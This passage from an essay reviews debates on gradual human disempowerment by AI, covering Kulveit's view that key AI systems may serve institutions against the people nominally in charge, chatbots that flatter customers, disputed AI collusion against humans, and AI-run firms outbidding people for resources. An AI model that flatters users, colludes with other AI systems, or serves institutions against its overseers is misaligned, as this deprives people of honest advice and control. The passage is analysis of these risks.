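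Finally, AI systems might act on people's behalf. An assistant that understood legislation could warn its user about a harmful law, and heads of government could ask their own assistants whether current policy would cost them their power. According to the essay, there is no good reason to expect a few dozen political and business leaders with truthful advice to compete until they have all lost control. Kulveit expects the most important systems to serve institutions instead, possibly against the wishes of the people nominally in charge. The essay's strongest argument for his view is that companies might stop selling truthful assistants because customers prefer flattering ones, a risk already evident in chatbots. Its guess is still that, if developers learn to make AI reliably do what its owners want, disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of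 power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

That estimate is less reassuring for most people than it appears. If a small group of owners keeps control, output still serves some human wishes, but everyone else depends on what the owners choose to share. Drago and Laine's argument requires only this milder outcome.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their position weakening can organise, vote, strike or refuse to use a technology, and Jedlička thinks it implausible that a society would slide into disempowerment without serious opposition. The criticism is strongest for the early stages, because strikes work when employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need will fade. But Jedlička also stresses that people act on what they expect,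 as bank customers do when they withdraw their savings after hearing a rumour. A political reaction could therefore come while workers still have leverage. It might not protect their welfare, though, since conflict can go badly for those who start it.

### Losing leverage and coming to harm

People who lose their bargaining power will not necessarily be harmed. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) observes that a single person has almost no bargaining power against a united society, with or without AI, yet societies very rarely unite to exploit someone. It also argues that there is no reason to expect AI systems to collude against humans, since those in China and America are unlikely to cooperate much, and that checks and balances will probably continue.

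The observation is correct but only partly applies here. Laws protect a lone individual because they protect everyone, and many other people have the power to defend those laws. That protection would be much weaker if nearly everyone lost leverage at once. The argument for gradual disempowerment also doesn't require collusion, because companies that compete fiercely could each decide separately to stop hiring.

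The most direct consequence of lost leverage is that people's welfare comes to depend on other motives, such as affection, principle, habit or law. In the schooling example, AI competition left the treasury $40,000 short for each child. A government that valued the child's education at more than that would still pay, and one that had grown rich on AI could easily afford to. Drago and Laine concede that abundance might leave people comfortable without any power, but they doubt this would last, because nobody could enforce the arrangement if those in charge changed their minds.

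Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, though their standard of living may still rise. In the absolute case, they can no longer get what they need to live, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Supporting people uses up resources, so anyone who pursues output alone has a reason to cut back on it, as they would with a by-product that takes resources to keep.

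The strength of that reason would depend on how much support costs and how fierce the competition is. If a decent living for everyone takes 20% of today's output, it would take only 2% of an economy ten times as large. A state that paid this would be at a small disadvantage against a rival that paid nothing, and the two could agree to both pay. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls for this kind of estimate in specific cases, such as pollution or the diversion of resources from food, and describes the original argument as too abstract to provide one.
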